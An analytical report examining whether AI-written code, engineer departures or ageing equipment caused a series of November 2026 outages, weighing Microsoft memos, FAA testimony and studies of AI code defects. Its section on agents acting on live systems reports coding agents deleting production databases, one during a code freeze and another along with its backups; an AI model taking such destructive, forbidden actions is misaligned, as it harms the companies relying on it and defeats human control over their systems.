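The spring buyouts fit the claim better than the October ones. Engineers who took them could have left by July, when Microsoft released the update, and had probably left by November, when it had to repair the damage. But at the company-wide rate, a team of 50 would have lost about half a person on average, though a team with many long-serving engineers would probably have lost more. Neither Landymore nor Goodwins connected any departure to the Exchange Online or gateway teams.

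An engineer who left in the spring would never have worked with the July update, so she could not have known about the new defect. But she might have known how the gateways behave when they are overloaded and how to bring them back without overloading them again. If she had still been there in July, she might also have pointed out that the test machines were too small. The departures could thus have mattered both before and during the outage, but whether they did depends on who left these teams and what the remaining engineers knew.

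Microsoft's public statements also don't settle whether more experienced engineers would have found the July defect sooner. On 13 November, nearly a day after the failure began, the company still attributed it mainly to the network upgrade. Either the engineers took most of that day to find the defect, in which case more experience might have saved hours, or they had found it earlier and Microsoft had not yet said so publicly.

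### The Code Red memos

Reuters obtained internal Microsoft memos about the repair, and Claims Journal published the Reuters report in full as *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026). Code Red is Microsoft's most urgent internal alert level. Jason Henderson, the president of M365 Core, the group responsible for the underlying services, told staff on 20 November that no incident in the history of Exchange Online had affected customers more. He made the overhaul his team's highest priority.

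Amanda Silver, a corporate vice president who oversees the same group, wrote in a memo three days later that engineers had worked through a "fog of war". They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, or nearly eight a minute if they sent them all during the 24-hour outage. They struggled to keep track of which explanations they were considering and what they had decided. The diagnostic data was scattered across several internal tracking systems. The outage also disrupted Teams, but Reuters did not report whether this affected the engineers' own chats.

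These are mainly problems of tooling and coordination. Even experts lose time when they have to gather data from several systems and follow eleven conversations. Reuters reported that Microsoft had deployed top engineering personnel, which is some evidence against the idea that nobody competent was left. But the company's best engineers may not be the ones who know the gateways best. People who know a system well can sometimes guess where a fault is even when the data is poor, so a loss of experience could have made the effects of the bad tooling worse.

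Silver and Henderson were writing for their own staff, so they had less reason to protect the company's image than they would have had in a public statement. This makes their memos good evidence that the tools were poor. Reuters reported nothing from the memos about departures or missing knowledge, but that is weak evidence that expertise was adequate. Executives at a large company know that memos leak, and few would tell their staff during a buyout that the company had already let the wrong people go.

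Microsoft's planned remedies address the way the servers failed. The company plans to use load shedding, in which an overloaded server rejects some requests so that it can keep handling others. It also plans to divide traffic by geography, which should make it harder for a failure in one region to spread. Its target for future outages is to restore service worldwide within an hour, compared with almost 24 hours in November.

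Microsoft also plans to use more AI agents to help engineers diagnose faults. Landymore questioned whether agents can make up for the people the company has lost. Agents can't replace everything those people knew, but LLMs are reasonably good at gathering data from several systems and summarising eleven chats. The plan doesn't show whether AI caused the outage, because it could make sense to use an agent to search the company's records whether a person or an LLM had written the defective code.

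Reuters reported that Lamanna said in the Code Red review that the affected component had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of ...". He probably meant that this one outage had used up ten years of permitted downtime, an allowance that engineers often set and call an error budget. If so, he was describing the size of the failure, not its cause. Spread over ten years, an outage of 23 hours and 50 minutes comes to about 2 hours and 23 minutes a year, or 99.97% uptime, which is a plausible target for business email. A less likely reading is that Microsoft had tolerated small failures in the component for a decade, which would suggest neglect from long before LLMs could write usable code.

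### Review, testing and upkeep

Another version of the claim is that the engineers who stayed had grown careless from relying on AI. Testing this would require the review history of the July update, which none of the published accounts described here includes. Even a careful reviewer might have approved the change, because lock contention is hard to spot by reading code. Code with this problem can give correct answers every time and fail only when many cores compete for the same data.

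According to Constantin, the contention is worse on newer servers with more cores, so Microsoft may have upgraded the servers its customers used without upgrading its test machines to match. Careless engineers could have caused such a lapse, but so could a tight budget or the departure of the person who used to update the tests.

Shortage of money is the least convincing of these reasons, because a few dozen larger test servers would have cost a tiny fraction of Microsoft's $190 billion of capital expenditure. If spending on AI harmed the gateways, it more likely did so by diverting engineers' time and managers' attention. That would fit Hanna and Muldowney's argument about neglected technical debt, but nobody has produced a budget, a staffing plan or an example of a postponed repair that shows it happening in this part of Microsoft.

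There is stronger evidence of weak upkeep in general. In another memo from November, Henderson complained that urgent patches took too long to reach all of the company's core services. One recent fix had taken five to six days, and he wanted the most urgent security fixes to take one day. Faster delivery would help engineers repair a known fault, but it would not have prevented this outage, because the July update had been running everywhere for months before the defect became apparent.

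Henderson also wrote that "all the work we have done over the years" had not been enough, and that he had reviewed the organisational and structural problems behind the failure. Reuters did not report what he found. The repairs listed in Microsoft's final report run into 2027, and 365Fanatic noted that some still had no date. A list that long suggests weaknesses built up over years, and at least some of them probably date from before Microsoft's programmers had LLMs to write code.

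## What is known about the FAA, Workday, AWS and other outages

Apart from Microsoft, only the FAA and its contractor have explained a failure in much detail. Workday, JPMorgan Chase and Apple each gave a cause in a sentence or two. When Hochstein compiled his list on 18 November, he could not find a cause for the failures at United, Marriott and Anthropic. The air traffic failure is therefore the best case outside Microsoft for testing whether AI-written code or the loss of experienced engineers played a part.

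### The router in El Dorado

L3Harris, a defence and technology contractor, owns and operates the network that carries radar data and communications between the FAA's sites. It has run the network since 2002, according to TechSpot's *Two routers that couldn't work together disrupted 18,000 US flights* (2026). By mid-November the company had finished more than 70% of the network's move from copper lines to optical fibre.

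*Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the account that Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, gave a House subcommittee on 1 December. In October, technicians tried and failed to install a new router, a device that directs data between parts of a network, at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. When they returned on 13 November, an undetected fault in the main fibre line caused the router to have trouble configuring itself. The technician didn't know about the fault and, in Bedford's words, "ultimately forced it through". This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, and the flood spread through the network to the control centres.

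The FAA estimated the flood of connection attempts at roughly 1,000 every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). An ordinary web server can handle that rate, but the FAA said the attempts destabilised its ageing equipment.

Duffy called the flood a "loop of data". In a loop, messages that a router sends out come back to it, and it sends them out again. If each router copies every message to two others and each step takes a tenth of a second, one message can become 1,024 within a second. Backup lines, which keep a network running when a cable breaks, also give the copies more routes.

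The FAA's early findings also pointed to a second site with radar equipment, in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites, and air traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., four and three-quarter hours after the trouble began. The FAA then switched off the function involved on more than 60 other Juniper routers and stopped installing new ones.

### Who blames whom for the ground stop

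The officials and companies disagree mostly about whose fault this was. Duffy gave the latest official finding on 2 December, when he said L3Harris had misconfigured the router. The day before, Bedford had blamed a "bad installation" on a flawed fibre line and called it the preliminary root cause, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). In a statement on 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said a recent copper-to-fibre upgrade of one circuit had made it worse. Juniper had said earlier that its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer".

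These accounts could all be right. The faulty fibre may have kept the router from configuring itself, the technician may have continued with a bad configuration, and a router of another type may have reacted badly to it. None of the accounts supports the simpler explanation that new fibre-optic cable alone caused the outage.

Each party also has a reason to emphasize its own account. An incompatibility would shift some of the blame to the manufacturer, while a bad configuration would leave most of it with L3Harris. L3Harris has had more at stake since 2 December, when the Department of Transportation asked its inspector general to investigate the company. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reported that Duffy's memo listed possible misrepresentations about testing, installation and monitoring. L3Harris welcomed the investigation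 but disputed Duffy's claim that it had failed to hand over test logs.

AI does not appear in any of these accounts, and Bedford had already said that he saw no evidence of it. The failure began with a technician, a faulty cable and a device that would not accept its settings, which is the main problem with blaming AI-written code. The technician could in principle have copied a bad setting from an LLM, but nobody has suggested that he did.

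L3Harris has, however, asked the router's manufacturer for a software change, so part of the fault may lie in the router's code. Neither company has said who or what wrote that code. L3Harris wrote that it had spent years testing and qualifying the network's hardware and software, which makes recent LLM-written code a less likely cause. But manufacturers regularly update router software.

People were also making this kind of mistake long before LLMs could write code. An FAA outage in 2009 delayed 820 flights, and the Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router that a Harris technician had misconfigured. Harris became part of L3Harris in 2019.

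### Old equipment and scarce skills at the FAA

Several people blamed the age of the FAA's systems. The headline of Shivaram Rajgopal's 20 November commentary, listed on Fortune's *Outage* page, said the FAA knew that 51 of its 138 systems (37%) were unsustainable. This shows that the agency had a serious problem with old equipment, but not that one of those systems failed on 13 November.

Age probably mattered in a more limited way. In the terms of the ferry example, the botched installation of a new router was the trigger, and the old equipment that failed to withstand the flood was the weakness that let it become an outage. But according to another headline on the Fortune page, from 17 November, the FAA afterwards switched off its new routers and relied on equipment that was 25 years old.

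The neglect began well before companies or governments spent heavily on LLMs. The FAA launched an earlier modernisation programme, NextGen, in 2003. *FAA Upgrade Called ‘Absolute Failure’ During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing* (Skinner, 2026) reports that Representative Troy Nehls called NextGen "an absolute failure" at the House hearing and said that the agency had deployed less than 20% of it. Congress approved $12.5 billion for a new overhaul last year, and the administration now wants another $50.1 billion. Duffy nearly doubled his request after the outage, which gives him a reason to stress the system's age. It is therefore more significant that he and Bedford both put the failed installation first.

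The FAA case fits the argument about missing engineers better, because Duffy told Congress that a shortage of skilled people had weakened the checks on the work that failed. When Senator Tammy Duckworth asked why his department had not supervised its contractors more closely, he admitted that the oversight had not been good enough. He said the jobs needed specialised technical expertise and that it had been "hard to get people with those skill sets".

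Duffy was talking about recruitment, though. His answer is consistent with the FAA having lost such people or never having had enough of them, and it doesn't support the idea that AI replaced anyone.

More expertise could have helped at two points. After the failed attempt in October, someone who knew the site well might have insisted on testing the fibre line before the technicians returned. On the day of the outage, the network recovered once L3Harris had blocked two sites, so finding them was probably the hard part. Duffy criticised the company for taking too long to do so. At Microsoft, by contrast, engineers also had to write a fix and bring overloaded servers back gradually, so a quick diagnosis would have saved a smaller share of the time.

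The contractor's staff may have lacked monitoring tools more than knowledge. Duffy told the Senate panel that L3Harris technicians at the Arkansas site were not adequately equipped to monitor for problems, the Associated Press reported, and the company has since promised to invest in better monitoring. An experienced engineer who couldn't see the traffic might have taken just as long to trace the problem to El Dorado and Amarillo. The inspector general's inquiry covers installation, quality control and monitoring, so it may reveal who did the work and what they could see.

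### Workday's standby site

Workday's outage came from its disaster-recovery site, a standby copy of the company's systems that is ready to take over if the main site fails. Hochstein found that services at this site had unexpectedly written to the production databases, the live ones that customers use, and left the data inconsistent. He relied on outlets and customers who were passing on what Workday had told them. One of those outlets, the trade site UC Today, attributed the outage in its headline to a backup test.

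For example, a nurse might have worked 42 hours, but her timesheet showed 38 until her manager corrected it on Thursday. If the standby copy dates from Wednesday and a program at the standby site saves its version to the live database, the timesheet goes back to 38 hours and the hospital underpays her by four. Nothing crashes and nobody sees an error message. The company must then work out which of its records are right while customers keep adding new ones. This would explain why Workday put the customer systems in WD1 into maintenance instead of letting people keep working.

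Data should flow from the live databases to the standby copy, so something allowed the standby programs to write in the other direction. The cause may have been a bug, a wrong address in a settings file, or a mistake in how someone ran the test. An LLM could have produced the bug or the wrong address, and a coding agent (an AI that writes and runs code) could have run the test incorrectly. But an engineer could have made any of these mistakes too, and there is nothing about AI in Hochstein's summary of what Workday told its customers.

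There is nothing in it about staffing either. Companies rarely run recovery tests, so only a few people may know how the two sites are connected, and losing one of those people could matter a great deal. That is a reason to ask Workday who planned the test and whether an earlier one had gone well under someone else.

### How large the AWS incident was

Some commentators counted AWS among the week's failures, while others saw it as the exception. Hochstein left it off his list. *AWS got hit by an outage too. Here* (Cedar News, 21 November 2026) reposted an unsigned column whose writer recalled an editor asking, "why is everything except AWS breaking?" The columnist thought it a great question and noted that AWS had stayed out of the headlines, though the title said it had an outage too.

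AWS had a problem on 15 November, but it appeared small in AWS's first notices. Eight minutes after the problem began, outages.live listed only sign-in, registration and Kiro, AWS's own AI coding tool, as affected. AWS said it was investigating and gave no cause. Kiro's presence on the list is not evidence that AI caused the problem, because the list shows only which services were affected.

AWS had had two broader incidents in about the previous eight days. In Oregon, customers could not reliably start new virtual machines for about 2 hours and 24 minutes, and many other services also failed. A similar problem in Tokyo lasted about 5 hours and 32 minutes. Both ended before Microsoft's outage began on 12 November, and neither became part of the public argument.

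The 15 November incident got attention quickly because people were already watching for failures. The German site Dr. Web published Seyfferth's (2026) report, *AWS meldet Verbindungsprobleme in der Region US-EAST-1* ("AWS reports connection problems in the US-EAST-1 region"), 17 minutes after the trouble started. The report included advice for companies with servers in Frankfurt.

By December there was little record of the November event at AWS. Haranas listed two AWS outages among the ten biggest cloud outages of 2026, one caused by drone strikes on data centres in the Middle East and the other by a cooling failure in the US East. The cooling failure was probably a different event, because AWS's notices on 15 November mentioned connectivity and not cooling.

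Amazon reportedly held a mandatory meeting in March about incidents related to AI, which may make people more likely to suspect AI whenever AWS has trouble, but only suspicion connects AI to this incident. The incident was small and has no stated cause, so it is weak evidence for or against any of the explanations.

### Chase's bug and Apple's update

JPMorgan Chase blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems" in a statement that Hochstein quoted. On-premise systems are machines that a company runs at its own sites instead of renting from a cloud provider such as AWS. The failure delayed payments through Zelle, a network that lets customers of different US banks send each other money. This helps explain why it affected people who did not bank with Chase.

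Chase is the only one of these operators besides Microsoft that has explicitly named a software bug, but its statement does not show whether AI-written code was involved. Its phrase "hardware systems" suggests that the bug was in software that runs a particular piece of equipment, such as a storage device. Banks usually buy such equipment with its software already installed. If Chase did so here, its own programmers and their use of LLMs had little to do with the bug, though the supplier's programmers may use LLMs too. Chase did not name the equipment or the supplier, or say how old the code was, so the bug could date from last month or from 2009.

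Apple told reporters that an internal update had triggered its outage. An update can contain new code, new settings or both, and Apple didn't say which in its explanation. An update would be the simplest way for AI-written code to cause an outage. An LLM writes a faulty change, a reviewer approves it, and the service breaks when the change goes live. Such an outage would also be the easiest to repair, since engineers can often roll back a change they have just made. Apple marked everything resolved on its status page the same day, which fits a rollback but doesn't prove there was one.

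Apple did not indicate in its explanation who or what wrote the update, who reviewed it, or whether the team responsible had lost people. Programmers were releasing bad updates long before LLMs existed, so the trigger alone gives little reason to suspect an LLM.

### United, Marriott and Anthropic

Besides losing crew messaging, United could not send pilots the final weight of their aircraft, which they need to calculate take-off speeds. A fault in an office system can therefore keep a working aircraft at the gate. United and Marriott both issued press statements, but Hochstein found no details in them about what had failed.

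Anthropic's status page recorded higher than usual error rates for its Claude chatbot, for the service that lets other companies' programs use its models, and for Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic presumably uses Claude Code on its own software, so it would be a natural place to look for failures of AI-written code that week, yet few of the people who blamed AI mentioned the company. Anthropic gave no cause that Hochstein could find, so the outage is a reason to ask whether AI-written code was involved, but it isn't evidence that it was.

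### How the cases bear on the claim

The FAA's outage, the second most disruptive failure of the week, counts against the claim that AI-written code contained the defect, because investigators blamed a botched installation. They could still find a flaw in the router's software, but someone would then have to show that an LLM wrote it.

The claim could more easily be true of Chase and Apple, because Chase reported a software fault and Apple may have had one. Workday's fault could have been in code, in settings or in the way somebody ran a test. The kind of fault at AWS, United, Marriott and Anthropic is unknown. The cause remains open in six or seven of these cases, so they can't count as evidence for AI-written code, old equipment or bad luck.

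The only real support for the argument about missing engineers comes from the FAA, where the secretary in charge admitted to weak oversight and a shortage of skills. That admission supports the part of the claim about engineers, but not the part about AI. The technician's decision to force the installation through also resembles the carelessness that Allen described in his own code reviews, but there is no sign that reliance on an LLM had weakened anyone's judgement in El Dorado. As for whether spending on AI delayed maintenance, the FAA's troubles with modernisation go back at least to 2003, and nobody has produced evidence of such a delay at any of the other organisations in this group.

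At least five of the ten organisations appear to have been changing or testing a system when it failed. Microsoft was carrying out maintenance, L3Harris was installing a router, Workday was testing its backups, Apple was releasing an update, and the NSA was reportedly installing a security patch. An LLM could have written some of these changes, and a more experienced engineer might have stopped others. But the Harris technician's work on a router in 2009 was the same kind of change, and neither explanation was available then.

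## Whether AI-written code fails more often

Almost no operator has disclosed who or what wrote the software that failed in November, so the claim that AI-written code contained the defect rests mainly on general evidence about such code. If AI-written code failed ten times as often as human-written code, there would be strong reason to suspect it in the outages at Chase or Apple, but if the rates were about equal, there would be no more reason to suspect it than the same amount of human-written code.

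### More defects or more changes

AI could cause more outages by making each change more likely to fail or by increasing the number of changes. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and 0.5% of them cause an incident, an unplanned disruption that is usually much smaller than the November outages. The company has 5 incidents a month. If its programmers use LLMs to make 3,000 changes a month with the same failure rate, it has 15. To stay at 5, it would have to cut its failure rate to about 0.17%. If LLMs halved the failure rate, the company would still have 7 or 8 incidents a month, so AI could make each change safer and still increase the number of incidents.

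If AI only increases the number of changes, an AI-written change is no more likely to cause an incident than any other. The company might also consider its 15 incidents acceptable, since it gets three times as many changes.

Some companies make many more code changes than they used to. At Spotify, AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes that programmers merged (added to the shared code) each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify responded by reviewing its reliability controls, including testing and the ability to roll changes back. In data from more than 28 million automated test and release runs, average throughput rose 59%, but almost all of the gain went to the top teams, according to Powell and Schmitt's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026). Powell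 and Schmitt work for CircleCI, which sells a service for such runs.

If changes trigger most outages, more changes should mean more outages. Woodruff cites a tracker from The Control Plane that lists 63 significant outages since 2020 at AWS, Microsoft's Azure, Google's cloud service and the network company Cloudflare. Changes triggered the vast majority of them. Nineteen of the 63 happened in 2026, compared with an average of about seven a year from 2020 to 2025. AI may have contributed to that increase, but the tracker may also be more complete for recent outages, and these providers run far more equipment than they did in 2020.

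### Why review may not keep up

Woodruff mainly argues that LLMs have made writing code much faster, while programmers read and understand it at about the same speed as in 2016. He imagines a team of eight with a fixed number of hours for code review. If each programmer produces three times as much code, the team must either spend most of its time on review or approve code without checking it properly. He thinks most teams drift into the latter without deciding to.

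If the eight engineers each spend five hours a week on review and the team makes 40 changes, each change gets an hour of reading. At 120 changes, each gets 20 minutes. If the changes are also 50% larger, the same amount of code that used to get an hour gets about 13 minutes. Woodruff's own example is a developer who approves 300 lines after ten minutes, or one line every two seconds, and who he says has "just clicked a button".

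Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, call this problem the "generation-review velocity asymmetry". Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read, discuss and then merge or reject. In the 177 public projects they compared, each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of pull requests merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of AI-written code, relative to human code. The result barely reached statistical significance, and together the six project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects. The result is in the direction Woodruff would expect, but it is weak evidence that review helps.

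Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) also provides some evidence from inside companies. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median time that pull requests spent in review rose 441.5%, and 31.3% more of them went through without review. The second figure means little without a starting level, since it could describe a rise from about 3% to 4% or from 30% to 39%. A longer time in review doesn't mean more careful reading, because a request can spend days waiting for someone to open it.

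Companies often try to relieve the bottleneck with AI reviewers, which reviewed a quarter of the pull requests in Faros's data. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that project members merged 45% of the 281 pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed and 68% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. This doesn't show that the AI tools missed more bugs, because people may have reviewed the most promising requests themselves and left the rest to the tools.

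Majors (2026), in *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, gives a reason companies may be slow to notice the problem. The person who ships a project quickly with AI gets the credit, while colleagues on other teams may spend months cleaning up after it. She thinks companies that avoid AI tools may go out of business, but warns that reliability suffers when engineers ship code faster than they can read it.

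### Google's survey

The best-known evidence that AI makes software less stable comes from DORA, a research programme at Google. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) draws on survey answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and over 100 hours of qualitative data. Respondents who used AI more reported higher throughput, meaning changes reached users faster or more often, but also lower stability, meaning more releases failed or needed urgent repair.

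In DORA's 2024 survey, throughput fell by an estimated 1.5% and stability by 7.2% for every 25% increase in AI adoption, according to the software company Encore (2026). By 2025 AI's effect on throughput had become positive, but its effect on stability had not. Harvey told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

DORA's researchers, quoted by RedMonk (2025), say they estimated the difference between two people with the same traits, environment and processes, one of whom used AI more. But the answers are self-reported, and no survey can match people on everything. For example, a tight deadline could lead a team both to use more AI and to skip its tests. And because 90% of respondents used AI at work, the survey mostly compares heavy users with light ones.

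Google sells AI coding tools and has no commercial reason to exaggerate their risks, which makes DORA's finding on stability more credible. Harvey and DeBellis attribute the instability largely to the volume of change, which they say causes problems at companies without strong automated testing and fast feedback. If they are right, the finding is weak evidence on whether an LLM writes worse code than a person.

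In May 2026 DORA published a report on the return on investment from AI. Darin Pope summarised it in DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) as a warning that AI without engineering excellence "just scales your problems". *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), by the blogger 7ynk3r, says that in the report's model the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, an increase of a fifth. 7ynk3r also repeats a 242% increase in incidents per pull request, but Faros had already published the same figure, so this probably isn't independent confirmation.

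### Figures from companies that sell tools

Faros sells a platform that measures the work of engineering teams. It analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, and compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher in the high-use quarters. Woodruff and others repeat this figure.

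Faros's reported 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, and each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests. If team sizes stayed constant, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%. A 242.7% rise would mean that the number of pull requests fell by more than half. Faros may have drawn the figures from different groups of companies, since it reported any measure with significant results and data from at least six companies. Averages of percentage changes can also mislead, because a team that goes from one incident to ten counts as a 900% increase.

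Bugs per pull request rose much less, by 28.7%, while the average request grew by 51.3%. If those two averages can be combined, bugs per line fell by about 15%. Faros acknowledges it has not yet tested whether the increase in bugs and incidents persists after adjusting for request size.

Another weakness is that Faros's comparison picks up anything else that changed over the two years, because most teams probably used AI least at the start and most at the end. This matters for the November claim because if a company laid off its senior engineers while it was adopting AI, the resulting incidents would look like an effect of AI. Faros did at least use records from company systems instead of opinions, and it found the same deterioration at companies with strong engineering practices, contrary to DORA's view that such practices offer protection.

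ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* reports a far lower estimate from another company, Cortex. It found that pull requests per author rose 20% and incidents per pull request rose about 23%, which together mean roughly 48% more incidents per author. The Faros and Cortex estimates differ tenfold on the risk of each change but are fairly close on the total, which suggests that an increase of about 50% is the safer figure to take from both. Even that is a correlation over a period when much else changed.

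*Our new report* (2025), from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI authorship with 150 that did not. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per request, compared with 6.45 in the other group. Logic and correctness errors were 75% more common in the AI group. Mistakes in concurrency, the kind of programming involved in Microsoft's July defect, were about twice as common.

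But CodeRabbit counted issues, not outages, and included poor names and untidy formatting along with serious errors. It did also find about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many critical and major issues in the AI requests. It counted issues per request and not per line, so larger AI requests would look worse even if each line were equally good. It treated requests without signs of AI as human-written, but warned that some may not have been. Hidden AI code in the human group would tend to make the measured gap too small. But CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in finding a large gap, because it sells a remedy for bad AI code.

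### Independent studies of public projects

Academic researchers have followed AI-written code after project members accepted it, which is more relevant to outages. They mostly study coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, where many agents' changes are labeled as theirs. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted how often someone reverted, or undid, a change. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, counted changes that later needed a fix, and used human checks and an LLM judge to confirm that the fix repaired that particular change. Xia and Miller traced individual lines of code.

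| Study | What the researchers counted | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Merged requests reverted within 90 days | Codex 6.1%, Claude Code 10.5%, Cursor 11.4%, Copilot 12.5%, Devin 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged requests that needed a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines that a bug fix changed within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |

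Kraishan's results are the most favourable to AI. People reverted changes from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes from human contributors, and only Devin did significantly worse than humans. Suspicious security patterns, such as a password written into the code, appeared in 2.9% of pull requests from agents and 4.6% of those from humans. However, most of the Codex pull requests came from projects that supplied no human ones for comparison, so Codex may have worked on easier projects. Kraishan also identified reverts from the wording of later changes to the same file, and some of those may have undone a different change.

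Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and people within the same projects, which is a fairer test. They found that the odds of a change later receiving a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a wide plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. Of the five agents, Codex had the highest share of changes that were later fixed, although it had the lowest rate of reverts in Kraishan's study. Both results can be true because people revert changes they don't want and fix those they want to keep. Codex opened 59% of the pull requests that fixed its earlier work, and a repair takes people little effort when an agent does it.

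Xia and Miller found no significant difference overall in how often later changes replaced human-written and AI-written lines. But corrective changes replaced AI-written lines at a 49% higher rate than human-written ones. Reverts, probably the closest of their measures to an emergency, were also more common for AI-written lines, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true rate could be much lower or much higher than for human-written lines.

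The results depend partly on the method of analysis. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, generally went unchanged for longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result varied with the method. The researchers also found no significant overall difference when they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. But the result about corrections depended on how they identified bug fixes, so the 49% figure is less secure than it looks.

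Agents also tend to make larger changes than people. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined the files that set up servers and networks, where a mistake can easily take a service down. The median human pull request changed 71 lines, compared with 247 for agents that disclosed their involvement and 302 for those that did not. Within the same projects, maintainers accepted the agents' pull requests less often than human ones. Reviewers can miss more in a large change, but these figures don't show that the agents' changes failed more often.

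None of these studies tested the strongest current models. Kraishan's study and the one by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues both used agents' work from December 2024 to July 2025, and Xia and Miller's data end in May 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes per change. The older results still matter for November because those weaker models wrote some of the code running that month, and a defect can be in code for months or years before it causes a failure.

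The studies also cover public projects, while banks and airlines keep most of their code private. People choose which tasks to give an agent, and if they choose the easy ones, agents will look safer than they are. Almost all the bugs in these studies were minor compared with one that stops email for a day.

### What the averages mean for one outage

Together, the studies that compared agents with people in the same projects suggest, with considerable uncertainty, that AI-written code needs perhaps one and a half times as many corrections as human-written code. Even if the same ratio held for serious failures, it would be weaker evidence about the cause of a particular outage than it seems.

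Xia and Miller cite Microsoft's estimate that AI produces close to 30% of its code. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 changes there are AI-written, and that 0.5% of human changes and 0.8% of AI-written changes cause an incident, so AI-written changes fail 1.6 times as often. The 700 human changes then cause 3.5 incidents and the 300 AI-written ones cause 2.4. A randomly chosen incident has a 41% chance of coming from AI-written code.

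But if people had written all 1,000 changes, there would have been 5 incidents instead of 5.9. Only 0.9 of the 5.9, or about 15%, happened because LLM-written code fails more often. On these assumptions, there is a fair chance that an LLM wrote Microsoft's July defect, but the outage would probably have happened even without AI. If AI had also increased the total number of changes, it would be responsible for more of the incidents, but the additional ones would be due to the number of changes rather than worse code.

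### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

The best-documented dispute about AI and outages at a large company concerns Amazon's shopping site. In early March 2026, the site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times report reposted in Nexa's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported four high-severity incidents in one week.

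On 10 March Amazon's retail engineers met to discuss the failures. The weekly meeting was normally optional, but senior vice president Dave Treadwell asked staff to attend this one. The Financial Times had seen a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many other systems. Techzine relays that the note also mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of AI for which best practices and safeguards were not yet fully established. According to a copy of Roytburg's article on JBizNews, someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from an internal document before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions.

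Amazon disputed much of this, writing that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, that its cause was "unrelated to AI", and that reviewing outages was a routine part of the meeting. It noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. A spokesperson quoted in Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* said that no incident involved AI-written code. In the one case involving AI, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent "inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

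"Unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The engineer made the mistake, and Amazon's systems let it spread further than it should have, but the agent's bad advice helped cause it. The denial about AI-written code is narrower and easier to believe, because a change can be AI-assisted without containing any code from an LLM. For example, an engineer might ask an agent which setting to use and then type it in herself. So the note and the denial could both be accurate.

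The deletion could mean that managers wanted to hide an embarrassing cause, or that someone checked a draft and found it wrong. Either way, Amazon's response suggests that it took the risk seriously. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, and that the company was considering "controlled friction", or extra checks, for important parts of the site. Those are sensible precautions even if AI caused only one of the incidents, but the approval rule depends on having enough senior engineers.

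### Agents that act on live systems

AI can also break a service without writing any faulty code. Woodruff mentions two cases in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In July 2025, one did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. In April 2026, another deleted a startup's database and all of its volume backups with a single command, in nine seconds.

Neither company's outage required a bug in its software. At the hypothetical ferry company, an LLM that wrote the limit of 999 orders would have left a latent defect, while an agent that deleted the passenger list would have caused the outage directly. Better code review could catch the limit but could not prevent the deletion, because the agent would not have submitted a change for anyone to read. To guard against the deletion, the company would need to restrict what the agent may do, require a person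 to confirm destructive commands, and keep backups that the agent cannot reach.

Amazon drew a similar lesson from an earlier interruption at AWS that involved its coding tool Kiro. It blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could cause trouble with any developer tool, and began requiring peer review for access to production systems. It also said the interruption was so small that no customer had asked about it. Amazon denied a Financial Times report of a second interruption.

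These cases show that coding agents can cause serious damage, but they are poor evidence that AI-written code is defective. Their causes are also easier to find than those of the November failures. An agent that deletes a database usually leaves a command, a time and an account name in the logs, so the company can often identify the agent as the cause within hours. None of the operators has reported finding such a command behind the November outages, and Microsoft denied early on that agents were involved.

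## Whether losing experienced engineers causes or prolongs outages

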